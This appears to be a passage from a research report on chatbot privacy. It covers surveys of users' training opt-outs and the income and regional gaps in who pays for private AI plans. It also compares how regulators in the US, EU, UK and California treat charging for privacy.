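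About 41% of Gumusel and colleagues' respondents said they were likely to review or adjust their privacy settings after a conversation, but far fewer people seem to do it. In the UK survey, only 15 of 211 participants (7.1%) had opted out of training. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 354 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support, a group with more reason than most to be careful. Each participant considered four of nine privacy controls. Of those who considered the training opt-out, 14% had used it for emotional conversations, compared with 46% for deleting a conversation.

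All of these figures depend on people remembering what they did in a settings menu. The companies can count opt-outs exactly from their own records, which would be a much better measure than any survey.

### Knowledge, concern and action

More than 80% of Zou's respondents said they were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for better privacy. Zou argues that this gap is mainly an information problem, though economists might see it as another case of the privacy paradox.

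The argument rests on a regression, which estimates how strongly each factor goes with an outcome when the others stay the same. The outcome was how many of five protective tools a person had used: temporary chats, deleting history, memory controls, using a chatbot without signing in, and paying for a more private plan. People who knew whether their assistant trained on their chats had used 0.34 more tools on average. Each extra point of concern on a 1-to-5 scale went with 0.17 more tools.

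Comparing those two numbers slightly overstates the relative effect of knowledge, because concern has four steps and knowledge has one. Someone at the top of the concern scale would be expected to use about 0.67 more tools than someone at the bottom (4 × 0.17), which is twice the effect of knowledge. But about 80% of respondents chose 4 or 5 for concern, so for most people concern accounts for a difference of only 0.17 tools. Knowledge divides users more evenly, so it better predicts which of them take precautions. Zou also found that knowledge of training practices was half as common among the oldest users as among the youngest, while concern was about the same.

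The direction of cause is less certain. Someone who opens the settings to delete her history may learn about training there, so protecting herself leads to knowledge rather than the reverse. The five tools also don't include the setting that controls training. The regression explains only 18% of the variation between people, so habit, convenience and luck could also matter a great deal.

Some people know the risks and have stopped trying to protect their privacy. Kwesi and colleagues identified 59 of their 354 participants (16.7%) as deeply resigned, meaning they thought no control could meaningfully protect them. One of them wrote, "Protection is just a word, not a guarantee." Telling them where to find privacy controls would probably change little, since they don't believe the controls work. They lack evidence that the company keeps its promise, which a help page can't supply.

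### What the design of the choice does

*Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025) distinguishes preset defaults from obstruction, which makes an option harder to choose than necessary, for example by putting refusal several menus away from acceptance. Anthropic's pop-up had a preset default but little obstruction. New ChatGPT users face both, since training is on by default and they have to go into the settings to turn it off.

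Ali and colleagues collected about 2.5 million posts from the subreddit r/ChatGPT, dating from December 2022 to July 2024, and used a trained classifier to pick out 30,240 on security or privacy. Users commonly complained that training was on by default and hard to turn off. One pointed out that OpenAI had renamed the switch from "chat history and model training" to "improve the model for everyone", which left online guides out of date. Another reported that a policy update had turned training back on after an opt-out, though this is one person's account. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Plus in February 2023, people discussed whether paying would keep their data out of training, which it did not.

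Some users also suspected that OpenAI punished people for opting out of training. They blamed the setting for a broken scroll bar, for trouble logging in to the iPhone app, and for not yet having the voice feature. Ali and colleagues found no difference in features between accounts with training on and off. A user who believes the rumour might leave training on to avoid a penalty that does not exist.

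Reddit posters are not typical users, and people with complaints post more than people without them. Only 1.2% of the posts concerned security or privacy.

A switch to opt out of training may not reassure people. Kwesi and colleagues asked participants how each of nine controls would affect their sense of protection, and the training opt-out came last. Many did not understand it. One was unsure whether training would affect only her own chatbot or everyone's, and others had apparently not thought about training until they read about the switch. Some who did understand it resented the arrangement, and one objected to "giving out valuable data for free". The researchers compared each control with deleting a conversation, so the low score means that the switch reassured people less than deletion did, not that they would feel safer without it. Their preference for deletion is partly mistaken,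 since deletion can't undo training either.

The timing of a notice seems to matter a lot. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) watched ten computer science students use a copy of ChatGPT for tasks such as summarising emails and searching contracts. The documents contained names, addresses and social security numbers. The researchers did not tell the students the study was about privacy. In the first session, nobody looked for the training switch, although it was in the same place as in the real product.

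In the second session, a panel appeared whenever a student tried to send a message containing certain personal details. It offered to disguise the details and linked to the setting that allows training on user data. Four of the ten students turned training off. A fifth student said "I would opt out of this", opened the setting, read a description matching ChatGPT's own, and decided to keep sharing. The provider's wording may have persuaded her that sharing was worthwhile or made opting out feel ungenerous.

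A study of ten students working with invented data can't show how often ordinary users would opt out. But the students knew the chatbot better than most people do, and they did not look for the setting until it appeared in front of them. The panel also presented the switch as a way to protect sensitive information rather than to "improve the model for everyone," and this framing may have encouraged some of the opt-outs.

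Privacy choices are harder to design when data can move from a chatbot to an email account or another company's app. In *Designing Privacy Choice in Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Liu, Li and Yao (2026) ran two surveys in which 486 participants responded to hypothetical scenarios, then interviewed 16 people. Participants sometimes trusted services from several companies more than services from one company when the purpose was personalisation, but felt more in control with a single company's services when data went to outsiders. Trust and a sense of control are evidently separate, so a settings page that improves one may not improve the other.

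### How people act when they know they are training an AI

If users did not care about AI training, telling them about it should not change what they do. Lauren Treiman and her colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. A player who wanted only money would accept every offer, but people often reject splits they find unfair.

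In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), 213 people each responded to 24 proposed splits of $10, half from other people and half from an AI. The researchers told 110 of them that their answers would train an AI they would meet in a later session. In every round, this group saw a webcam icon and a line of text reminding them of the training. The other 103 heard nothing about it.

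The people training the AI rejected more unfair offers ($1 to $3) than other participants did, but treated fair offers the same way. Rejecting an offer could cost them a little real money, because each participant received 5% of the result of one randomly chosen round. Turning down $2 in that round meant losing 10 cents. In a second experiment, people also rejected more unfair offers when only strangers would deal with the AI they were training, so self-interest doesn't explain the result.

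Treiman, Ho and Kool extended this to five experiments in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024). Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. The change persisted when participants played again after the researchers told them their answers would no longer train an AI. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the new behaviour had become a habit.

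These participants knew about the training because the researchers told them and kept reminding them. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026), in *Opting In?*, came closer to a chatbot user's situation by asking some people to opt in to training and offering them information about how it would work. Most opted in, and most chose not to read the information. Those who opted in without reading it behaved like people who did not know about the training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. People spent about as long reading a longer explanation as a short one, and their behaviour changed in the same way.

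People who chose to read the information may already have been more conscientious, so the information may not have caused all of the difference. Even so, the result counts against treating a click as proof of informed consent. Those who clicked without reading had agreed to training, but agreeing did not visibly change their behavior.

The experiments don't suggest that informed people would refuse. Participants who knew about the training tried to teach the AI to be fair, at a small cost to themselves, which looks more like cooperation than objection. An informed chatbot user might correct mistakes more carefully or leave out a relative's name. A company that wants natural conversations therefore has some reason not to remind people that it is learning from them.

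### Whether silence means agreement

Defenders of the current defaults can say that the companies publish their terms, that most of the switches are free, and that Anthropic presented the choice to every continuing user. They can add that many people don't mind. In the UK survey, 74% of participants were either not at all or only slightly concerned about companies training on chats, the mildest reaction to any of the ten scenarios. The low average price that Zou's respondents put on avoiding training is consistent with this, as is the Swiss participants' willingness to donate their conversations.

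In the UK survey, 15 of the 61 participants who knew they could opt out of training had done so. If everyone knew about the setting and behaved like those 61, the opt-out rate would rise from 7% to about 25%. The true figure could be lower, because people who have noticed a privacy setting probably care about privacy more than most. It could also be higher if people were told at the right moment, as the ten students were. This evidence suggests that a sizeable minority would opt out if they knew they could, but most people would probably go on sharing their data.

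Users may also be unconcerned partly because they don't connect training with its consequences. Only 9% of the UK participants chose one of the two highest levels of concern about training, while 42% did so for an attack that forces a chatbot to reveal other users' data. Yet such attacks can exploit what a model has memorized in training. A fully informed person might still be unconcerned, since there is no known case of a major chatbot repeating an ordinary user's private chat to a stranger, but she would have considered the risk and judged it small.

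So the defence works for people who saw a clear notice, understood that training is permanent and left the switch on. It is also a fairly good prediction of what most users would choose. It does not show that the 71% of UK participants who did not know about the opt-out agreed to anything.

Silence would be just as hard to interpret under an opt-in rule, since many people who would happily share their data would never get round to saying so. But someone left out by accident can join later, while someone included by accident under an opt-out rule can't remove what the model has already learned from her. That is a good reason to ask first if a company can get enough variety from volunteers, as the training studies suggest it might.

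## Who ends up on which terms

The complaint that only some people can now afford privacy depends on who holds which plan. Only the companies have a full count, so everyone else has to rely on bank records, surveys and the usage figures OpenAI chooses to publish, and these measure different things.

### Who pays for AI

*Not quite mAInstream* (Bank of America Institute, 2026) traces payments from the bank's US customers to AI companies. About 3% of households paid, and the median amount was $20 a month. The bank PNC found about 2% in its own card data, according to Illingworth's *Everyone Says They Use AI. Almost Nobody Pays For It* (2026).

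Surveys of users give much higher figures. In Zou's survey, 32% of ChatGPT users and 18% of Gemini users had a paid plan. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) found that 25.5% of US AI users were paid subscribers in March 2026.

Part of the gap exists because the sources count different people. The banks include every household, and about half of US adults have never used a chatbot, so the banks' figures would roughly double if they covered only users. The banks also miss plans that employers buy, and may miss subscriptions paid for through an app store or with another bank's card. The survey figures are probably too high, because people who answer online surveys for money are likely to use AI more than most.

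Figures from elsewhere fall in between. Bitkom's figure for Germany rose from 8% to 13% in a year, according to heise online's *Survey*. At Middlebury, a US liberal arts college, 12.7% of students who used AI had the paid version of ChatGPT, according to *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025). On all of these measures, at least two-thirds of users pay nothing.

Richer households are more likely to pay for AI. Bank of America Institute found that the share paying was highest among households earning more than $125,000 a year, although fewer than one in 25 of them paid. Households earning between $75,000 and $125,000 are catching up, and their median spending on AI grew more than twice as fast as the richest group's in February 2026.

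The share of users who pay varies less with age than one might expect. Users under 26 sent roughly half of all ChatGPT messages from adults, according to a World Bank blog post. But in Zou's survey, 35% of users aged 18 to 24 paid, close to the peak of 39% among those aged 35 to 44. The lowest share was 24%, among people 65 and over, but only 72 of them took part, so the true figure could be ten points higher or lower.

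ChatGPT Plus removes ads but still lets OpenAI train on conversations by default, so the income gap in subscriptions leads to a gap in who sees ads but hardly any gap in whose conversations OpenAI may train on.

### Protection through an employer

A worker whose firm signs a business contract gets the strongest terms without paying for anything or choosing anything. Zou separated people who pay for their own plan from those whose employer or school provides it:

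| Service | Pay for their own plan | Have a plan through work or school | Have no paid plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 25% | 7% | 68% |
| Claude | 23% | 11% | 66% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 8% | 20% | 72% |
| Gemini | 12% | 6% | 82% |
| Grok | 18% | 3% | 79% |
| Perplexity | 21% | 9% | 69% |
| DeepSeek | 15% | 5% | 80% |

Ninety-three percent of ChatGPT users either have no paid plan or pay for their own, and all of them are on consumer terms. Some of the other 7% may also be on consumer terms, because an employer can reimburse a worker for a Plus subscription without signing a business contract. Microsoft's Copilot is the only product whose paying users mostly get it through an employer or school.

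Zou does not report employer plans by income, but use at work gives a hint. In finance, professional and technical services, information and healthcare, between 80% and 84% of AI users use it for work. Many jobs in these industries pay well, and firms that hold confidential records have more reason than most to want a contract. Cleaners and drivers are less likely to have an employer that buys one.

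However, people do a lot of work on their personal accounts. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified a sample of messages sent on OpenAI's consumer plans up to July 2025. About 30% were related to work, according to OpenAI's own summary, *How people are using ChatGPT*. Work use was more common among educated people in highly paid professional jobs. High earners may therefore be more likely both to have a business account and to put clients' documents through a consumer one.

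A business contract also protects the employer more than the worker. If a nurse asks her hospital's chatbot about her own depression, the question is kept out of training, but her employer controls the account. If she asks at home on her own account, the consumer default applies. Well-paid people probably have their most private conversations on consumer terms too.

Self-employed and informal workers have no employer to sign an AI provider's terms for them. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) draws on the full ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan who did small paid tasks online. Probably few of them held salaried office jobs. They used ChatGPT for work such as CVs, job applications, letters to clients and articles. When a freelancer in Lagos asks ChatGPT to polish a letter to a client, the client's details get whatever protection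 her personal settings provide.

Students similarly depend on their universities, and those at universities without an education contract use consumer plans. At Middlebury, 88.1% of AI users were on the free version of ChatGPT. In a 2024 survey at Harvard, 29.7% paid for a plan.

### Income, education and knowing where the switch is

Most ways to protect a conversation are free, so poorer people could in principle protect themselves as well as richer ones. Zou's regression, which used the number of protective tools each person had tried out of five, suggests that they do slightly better. Among people with the same education, knowledge and concern, each step up the survey's income scale was associated with using 0.054 fewer tools. Each step up in education was associated with using 0.078 more.

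Higher income went with slightly fewer of the five tools, the opposite of what the simple story predicts. This was true even though one of the tools was paying for a more private plan, which richer people can do more easily. The effect is small, since it would take more than six steps of income to offset the 0.34 extra tools that went with knowing whether one's assistant trains on chats.

The regression compares people with the same education, so it does not show that rich people as a group protect themselves less. They tend to have more education, which is associated with more protection. Another of the five tools is using a chatbot without signing in, which some people may do because they never made an account rather than to protect their privacy.

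Age divides people more clearly than income. Each extra year of age was associated with using 0.008 fewer tools, so a 65-year-old would have used about 0.32 fewer than a 25-year-old who knew and cared just as much. The actual gap is wider because knowledge of training practices halves from the youngest users to the oldest. Retired people also have no employer to choose the terms for them. A retired teacher with a good pension could afford any plan and still leave training on because nobody has told her about it.

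Workers whose employers restrict AI use had used 0.17 more tools on average. People may learn from rules at work to take precautions at home, but cautious people may also be more likely to work in industries that have such rules.

People with different incomes also tend to use different chatbots. The share of people earning more than $100,000 is 20 percentage points higher among those who mainly use Claude than among those who mainly use Gemini. Gemini users lose their saved chat history if they refuse training, so the group that earns less on average also gives up more by refusing. But people probably choose Gemini for convenience, not because they can't afford Claude, which also has a free plan.

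### Free plans in India

By May 2025, ChatGPT adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones, according to OpenAI. India had more than 100 million weekly users by February 2026 (Gupta, 2026, *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers*).

In late 2025 three companies gave away AI subscriptions in India. OpenAI offered a free year of ChatGPT Go from 4 November. Perplexity, an AI search company, gave customers of the mobile network Airtel a year of its Pro plan, which costs $200 elsewhere. According to Analytics India Magazine, Google gave 18 months of its AI Pro plan to customers with an unlimited 5G package from Jio, India's largest network, starting with those aged 18 to 25. Google's offer did little for the poorest Indians, who are unlikely to have a 5G phone.

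OpenAI's India executive, Pragya Misra, called the company's offer part of a "continued India-first commitment" and a way to make the tools more accessible. Five AI analysts said in Reuters' *With freebies, OpenAI, Google vie for Indian users and training data* (2025) that the offers would also help companies gather training data from a country with many languages. This is plausible because Jin and colleagues found that data from many people improves a model more than the same amount from a few.

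The plans' terms fit that explanation. If OpenAI applies Go's usual training default in India, the free year did not change users' protection against training, but its higher message limit let OpenAI collect more data from each person.

There is also evidence that the companies wanted paying customers. ChatGPT Go renews at ₹399 a month unless the user cancels, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro* (2026). Kanchwala's *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99* (August 2026) reported that some subscribers who tried to cancel were getting a discounted price for three months. A company that wanted only data could move those people to the free plan, where it can also train on their chats. The offers probably served both purposes, and outsiders can't tell which mattered more.

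The terms also got worse during the free year, because OpenAI brought ads to Free and Go accounts in India in late August 2026. Someone who claimed the offer on its first day would have had ads for about the last ten weeks of that year. If she let the plan renew, she would now be paying ₹399 a month for a service with ads.

Conversations on these accounts are often personal. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that 55% to 64% of conversations in each of the four countries they studied were for personal use rather than work or study. Health was a common subject in India and Brazil, religion in Nigeria and Pakistan, and self-reflection in Brazil. The share of conversations in which people mainly expressed themselves grew from a few percent to about a fifth or more in every country. The participants handed over their histories for money, so people with more to hide are probably missing from the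 sample.

Where a person lives can affect her privacy more than what she pays. Under Google's European exception for the unpaid Gemini API, a developer in Zurich can test her app for free without Google using her prompts for product development, while a developer in Bengaluru has to pay for the same protection. The exception mostly covers rich countries.

### The weight of $20 a month

The same price is a much larger burden in a poorer country. Census figures cited by the Bank of America Institute (2026) put the US middle-income range at $60,000 to $130,000 a year. Someone at the bottom of that range earns $5,000 a month before tax, and a $20 subscription takes:

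$20 ÷ $5,000 = 0.4%

For India, assume a worker on ₹20,000 a month and an exchange rate of ₹90 to the dollar. The subscription then costs ₹1,800:

₹1,800 ÷ ₹20,000 = 9%

These incomes are round figures for typical earners, not official medians. The table applies them to four ways of using AI, including the month of light API use that cost 35 cents at OpenAI's prices.

| Monthly cost | US worker on $5,000 | Indian worker on ₹20,000 |
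|---|---|---|
| Light use of OpenAI's API, $0.35 | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| ChatGPT Go, $8 in the US and ₹399 in India | 0.2% | 2% |
| A $20 subscription | 0.4% | 9% |
| Confer's encrypted chatbot, $35 | 0.7% | 16% |

The American would have to pay $450 a month to spend the same share of income as the Indian worker. The gap would still be large if the Indian worker earned ₹40,000 a month, because the $20 plan would take 4.5% of that income, about 11 times the American's share.

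OpenAI charges Indians about half as much for Go as it charges Americans, which makes the plan affordable for many more people. But Go is the paid plan with ads. To avoid them, the Indian worker would have to spend 9% of his income on Plus, if it costs the same as in the US, or go back to the free plan and accept fewer messages in exchange for no ads, where OpenAI offers that setting.

On the API, better privacy terms don't depend on paying more, so an Indian student who can write a short program can get better terms than an American who pays $200 a month for ChatGPT Pro. But using the API this way takes programming skill, which education and income help people acquire.

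### What free access is worth

These disadvantages come with a benefit that most users do not pay for. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated its size in surveys of US adults in July 2025 and March 2026. They asked each AI user whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500, and used the share who accepted each amount to estimate how much compensation people would need.

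| Compensation for a month without AI | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average user | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median user | $3.39 | $11.48 |

(The 2025 median also appears as $2.27 in the text of the paper.) The average is almost eleven times the median because a minority value AI very highly. In 2026, 12% of people turned down even $500. If each of them is counted at $500, they account for about $60 of the $124.50 average.

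Across all US users, the 2026 average adds up to $172 billion a year. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare this with the AI companies' estimated $14.2 billion in worldwide consumer revenue and conclude that users get most of the value. Participants didn't have to give up AI and received no money, so the amounts are hypothetical, like Zou's prices for privacy.

Income was only weakly related to how much people valued the tools, and a college degree made no significant difference. If a person earning $30,000 a year and a person earning $125,000 both value AI at $11.48 a month, that is about 0.5% of the first person's income and 0.1% of the second's. This supports the argument that free plans help people who could not otherwise pay. How often people use AI matters far more than income. The median value was $36.90 a month higher for regular users than for infrequent ones, and regular users also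 leave the most data with their providers.

People answered the Stanford question about AI as they already use it, so someone who dislikes training should already have asked for less compensation. Zou's $2.97 for training therefore shouldn't be subtracted from the $11.48. But the $11.48 leaves out any cost people don't know about. The casual user in the versioning example lost $2 a month because she misjudged the cost of training. A median American who made the same mistake would still come out $9.48 ahead, and the free plan would leave her worse off only if its unnoticed costs to her exceeded $11.48 a month. The calculation also ignores any harm to the people she writes about.

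The $11.48 is the value of having AI at all, so it measures what users would lose from a privacy rule only if the rule made companies withdraw their free plans. Most proposals to change the defaults would leave those plans in place. The survey also covered only the United States, and a month of AI may be worth more or less to a student in Lagos with no tutor.

### The missing measurement

No study measures how much privacy AI users lose at each level of income. Bank of America can see what its customers earn but not their chatbot settings. Zou asked about income and precautions, but the list of precautions left out the setting that controls whether chats are used for training, and the survey could not detect harm. OpenAI knows who has opted out, but its *Signals individual data* (2026) does not include income or opt-out rates. It breaks down the use of personal accounts by age, country and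 whether a user's first name is typically masculine or feminine.

OpenAI could provide some of the missing data by publishing opt-out rates by country and, within the United States, by the average income of the user's area. That would show whether poorer users are more likely to leave training on. Measuring how much they lose is harder, because it also requires finding out whether leaked conversations and badly targeted ads do more harm to people who have less money to recover from them.

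## How regulators treat charging for privacy

Several regulators did not know how much privacy people lose at each income level when they had to decide whether companies may charge for it. The best-known US case is GigaPower, a fibre broadband service that AT&T launched in Austin, Texas, in December 2013. It cost $70 a month for customers who let AT&T track their web browsing to sell targeted ads, and $99 for those who refused.

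### AT&T's $29 and the FCC's rule

Refusing tracking cost AT&T customers $348 a year, a 41% premium, compared with the 4% that shoppers paid for privacy in the Pittsburgh experiment. Privacy could more than double the advertised price of plans that included video, according to the Benton Institute's *AT&T's GigaPower plans turn privacy into a luxury that few would choose*. A legal note on JD Supra adds that AT&T could still collect browsing data for "other purposes", even from customers who paid.

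AT&T called the $29 a discount that advertisers paid for. Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford computer scientist, called it "a huge penalty" meant to make tracking seem normal (Fierce Network). The right description depends on what AT&T would have charged without the tracking programme. When the company dropped the programme in autumn 2016, it gave every customer the lowest rate (Pressman, 2016, *Here's Why AT&T Internet Customers Won't Pay Extra for Privacy Anymore*). That suggests $70 was a viable price without the ad money, although a company under public criticism may accept a lower profit for a while.

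AT&T said that few people refused the tracking. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog replied that AT&T advertised only the lower price and customers had to follow two links to learn about the tracking. Low demand for the private plan was therefore weak evidence that customers didn't mind the tracking.

In October 2016 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecoms companies, adopted privacy rules for broadband. It had first proposed to ban discounts for data altogether, but the final order, FCC (2016), banned only "take-it-or-leave-it" offers, in which a customer who refuses to share data gets no service. Providers could still offer discounts if they met three conditions:

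- They had to explain clearly what they would collect, how they would use it and who would receive it, and describe the equivalent private plan at least as prominently.
- Customers had to opt in.
- Customers had to be able to change their minds easily at any time.

Supporters of discounts told the FCC that the discounts helped poorer customers get online. Opponents said that people struggle to put a price on privacy, that the discounts would harm people with low incomes most, and that a private plan could cost up to $800 more a year. The FCC found the evidence mixed and kept the power to act against inflated prices case by case.

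Broadband companies asked the FCC to weaken or drop the rule, over the objections of groups such as the Center for Democracy & Technology, which filed its opposition in March 2017 (CDT, 2017). That spring, Congress used the Congressional Review Act to repeal the whole set of privacy rules before the notice and consent requirements had taken effect, so the rule was never really tested. The Act also stops an agency from reissuing a substantially similar rule unless Congress authorises it.

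The unpaid Gemini API outside Europe would not have violated the FCC's ban, because developers can pay to keep their prompts private, though neither it nor ChatGPT's training default would have met the opt-in condition. But the FCC justified its rules partly by how much people depend on broadband, and switching chatbots is easier than switching internet providers.

### Meta and pay-or-consent

European regulators have spent longer on the same kind of offer. In November 2023 Meta began asking Facebook and Instagram users in the EU either to consent to the use of their data for personalised ads or to pay a monthly fee, starting at €9.99, for a version without ads. This arrangement is known as pay-or-consent.

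Meta relied on a July 2023 judgment against it, in which the EU's Court of Justice said that people who refuse consent should get an equivalent service "if necessary for an appropriate fee". In *Why the Commission's Decision Undermines the Goals of the DMA*, Lamb (2025), Meta's vice president for legal affairs, reads this as permission to offer a subscription as the alternative. Critics read "if necessary" as a condition Meta had to meet.

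The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national privacy regulators, took the stricter view in Opinion 08/2024 of 17 April 2024, which covers large online platforms and behavioural advertising. PPC Land's *EU Data Watchdog* lists the opinion's main tests. In a passage quoted by Nordot, the EDPB also wrote that platforms that charge should seriously consider offering an additional free version whose ads use little or no personal data. The right-hand column below applies the tests to chatbots by analogy.

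| Test | What a regulator would ask | Closest chatbot case |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | Is it so high that it pushes people into consenting? | ChatGPT Go subscribers pay $12 a month more for Plus to remove ads |
| Detriment | Do people lose something by refusing? | Gemini users who refuse training lose their saved history |
| Power | Can people realistically go elsewhere? | Usually yes, since several rivals have free plans |
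| Granularity | Can people accept one use and refuse another? | Claude's single switch covers both training and retention |
| Free alternative | Is there a free version that uses less data? | ChatGPT Free without ads, but with fewer messages |

A second law, the Digital Markets Act (DMA), applies to very large platforms, known as gatekeepers. These platforms must get consent before combining a person's data across their services, and must offer anyone who refuses a less personalised but equivalent version. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million because neither of the two options it gave users was such a version, according to SCL's *European Commission finds Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act* (2025). Meta said it would appeal.

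By then Meta had changed the offer. PPC Land reported that in November 2024 Meta cut the subscription price by 40% and added a free version with ads that, by Meta's account, used 90% less data. In December 2025 the Commission acknowledged a further promise, described in *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025), to let users choose between sharing all their data and sharing less of it in return for less personalised ads.

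After Meta introduced that version in January 2026, the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC, 2026) concluded that it still broke EU law, partly because the wording and design steered users towards consent. BEUC asked the Commission to consider fines that grow until Meta complies. Check My Ads (2026), which campaigns against abuses in online advertising, backed BEUC's analysis in an open letter.

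The Commission's remedy is a free version that uses less data, which makes it less important to find the right fee. The UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), instead accepts pay-or-consent if the fee is appropriate and people have a real choice, according to guidance it published in January 2025. In September 2025 it welcomed Meta's plan to offer British users either personalised ads or a subscription from £2.99 a month. The Commission had punished a similar two-way choice with a much higher price.

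### When a free service is not free

In the latest European development, an adviser to the Court of Justice of the European Union, Advocate General Laila Medina, sided with a German consumer association against Facebook on 19 November 2026. The association had sued because Facebook's registration page said in February 2015 that the service "is and remains free". According to the Court's summary of her opinion, *A social network is not free when you pay with your data* (2026), consumers are paying if they have to hand over personal data for commercial use, so the company may not call the service free. This does not apply to data that a company uses only to run the service or to meet legal duties.

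The judges have not yet ruled and can disagree with her. If they agree, the effect on AI plans will depend on what "have to" means. ChatGPT Free lets people refuse training without losing anything, so OpenAI could argue that it requires no such payment. Google would find that harder to argue for the Gemini app, where people who refuse lose their saved history. Either way, a ruling would change how companies describe these plans but would not ban them.

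### What California would make a company calculate

California is unusual in tying the price of privacy to the value of the data. Under regulations from the state's privacy agency, the CPPA, a company may not charge people more, or give them a worse service, for using their privacy rights unless the difference is "reasonably related" to what their data is worth to the company. If the company can't estimate that value in good faith, it may not offer a different price or service. The current text (CPPA, 2026), in force since January, keeps both the price rule and the section on valuing data.

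California's regulations give the example of a music service with a free plan and a $5 plan, in which only paying customers can stop the sale or sharing of their data. This pricing is unlawful discrimination unless the $5 is reasonably related to the data's value. According to a JD Supra article, the state's Attorney General has said that giving away a product in exchange for data falls under these rules.

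Suppose an AI company charges $20 a month for a private plan, and $12 for the same plan if the subscriber lets it use her conversations. A million people take the discount. The company earns $30 million a year from their data and spends $6 million collecting and cleaning it. It estimates that losing a tenth of these people's chats would cost it $600,000 a year, because the model would learn most of the same things from the rest. It could also replace each person's chats by buying 20 examples a month from contractors at 40 cents per example.

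| Way of valuing the data | Calculation | Value per person per month |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal value | $600,000 ÷ 100,000 people ÷ 12 | $0.50 |
| Profit | ($30 million − $6 million) ÷ 1 million ÷ 12 | $2.00 |
| Revenue | $30 million ÷ 1 million ÷ 12 | $2.50 |
| Replacement cost | 20 × $0.40 | $8.00 |

The $8 discount looks justified under the last method and four times too large under the profit method. The regulations list eight methods, including marginal value, revenue, profit and any other reliable method that a company uses in good faith. The company can choose any of them but has to document its choice. A regulator that wanted a firmer limit would have to specify the method.

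The rule limits the price difference based on the data's value to the company, not the harm to the user from sharing it. If required to use the profit method, the company could charge about $2 a month for privacy, less than the $2.97 that Zou's respondents would pay on average to keep their data out of training. Someone with a dangerous secret would save much more relative to what they would be willing to pay.

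California's rule could also block the inflated discounts for consent in Choi and colleagues' model, because the company would have to justify them. But the rule may not cover AI training. California's right to opt out applies to the sale and sharing of data, and a company that trains its own model on its customers' chats may be doing neither.

### Training on chatbot conversations

Christakis observes that regulators have focused on the personal data companies scrape from the web and given much less attention to what people type into chatbots. Their actions in 2025 mostly fit that description. In April, Ireland's privacy regulator opened an inquiry into how X used public posts to train Grok. In January, Italy's regulator came closer to addressing what people type into chatbots when it restricted DeepSeek's use of Italians' data, after asking, among other things, what data the company trained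 on and finding the answers inadequate.

In October 2025 the Commission and the EDPB published draft guidelines on how the DMA and the GDPR, the EU's general privacy law, fit together. According to Digital Watch's *Public consultation*, the guidelines would require gatekeepers to get separate consent before combining data from different services, including for AI training. For example, a gatekeeper would need a person's consent to train a model on their chats and emails together.

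EU governments are moving towards requiring consent less often in other areas of data law. On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents them, announced its position on a package of changes to data law (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). A new Article 88bis would let companies use personal data to develop and run AI on the basis of "legitimate interest", which does not require consent, though people would keep the right to object. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus* that many AI companies already rely on this basis, but its legality is disputed, and the change would settle the dispute in their favour.

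The Austrian privacy group noyb argues in *AI* that the article would also cover chats from years ago and people who have never been customers of an AI company, and calls the plan "digital expropriation". noyb is a campaign group and describes the broadest reading, but official advisers also had doubts. According to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, the EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor saw no need for the new legal basis in February 2026. Both bodies wanted a clearer right to object and more transparency if lawmakers kept it.

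None of this is law yet. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the European Parliament expects to agree its own position in February 2027, and negotiations with the Council can start only after that. A separate but related package, which delayed parts of the EU's AI Act, has been in force since July 2026. If the Council's text passes, the opt-out that ChatGPT and Claude users already have will have a firmer legal basis in Europe, and a general duty to ask for consent first will be less likely.

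The UK regulator's guidance on charging for privacy covers advertising and does not settle what a chatbot company may do with conversations. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warned in 2024 that it may be unfair or deceptive for a company to quietly change its terms so that it can train AI on data it already holds. Anthropic's 2025 change does not fit that description well, because the company announced it in a pop-up and applied it only to new or resumed chats. In September 2025, for a study that did not accuse them of wrongdoing, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet, to provide information about their companion chatbots, including how they use personal information from conversations.

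### Who would gain and who would pay

A free opt-out on every plan would most help Gemini app users and developers on the unpaid Gemini API outside Europe. It would cost providers little, because most already offer one and few people use it. It would not help people who never find the setting. Christakis would also stop a thumbs-up from overriding a refusal, and would keep training separate from chat history and retention. Those changes would help people who have already made a choice and believe it is being followed.

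A cap on the price difference would help people who want privacy but can't afford it. The cost could fall on other customers or on the company. In the California example, a company that had to shrink its $8 gap to $2 could cut the private plan to $14 and take the loss, or raise the discounted plan to $18 and charge people who are happy to share their data $6 more. AT&T voluntarily gave everyone the lower price, but a company under a cap might choose differently. A cap would change nothing for training on ChatGPT, because the private option already costs the same.

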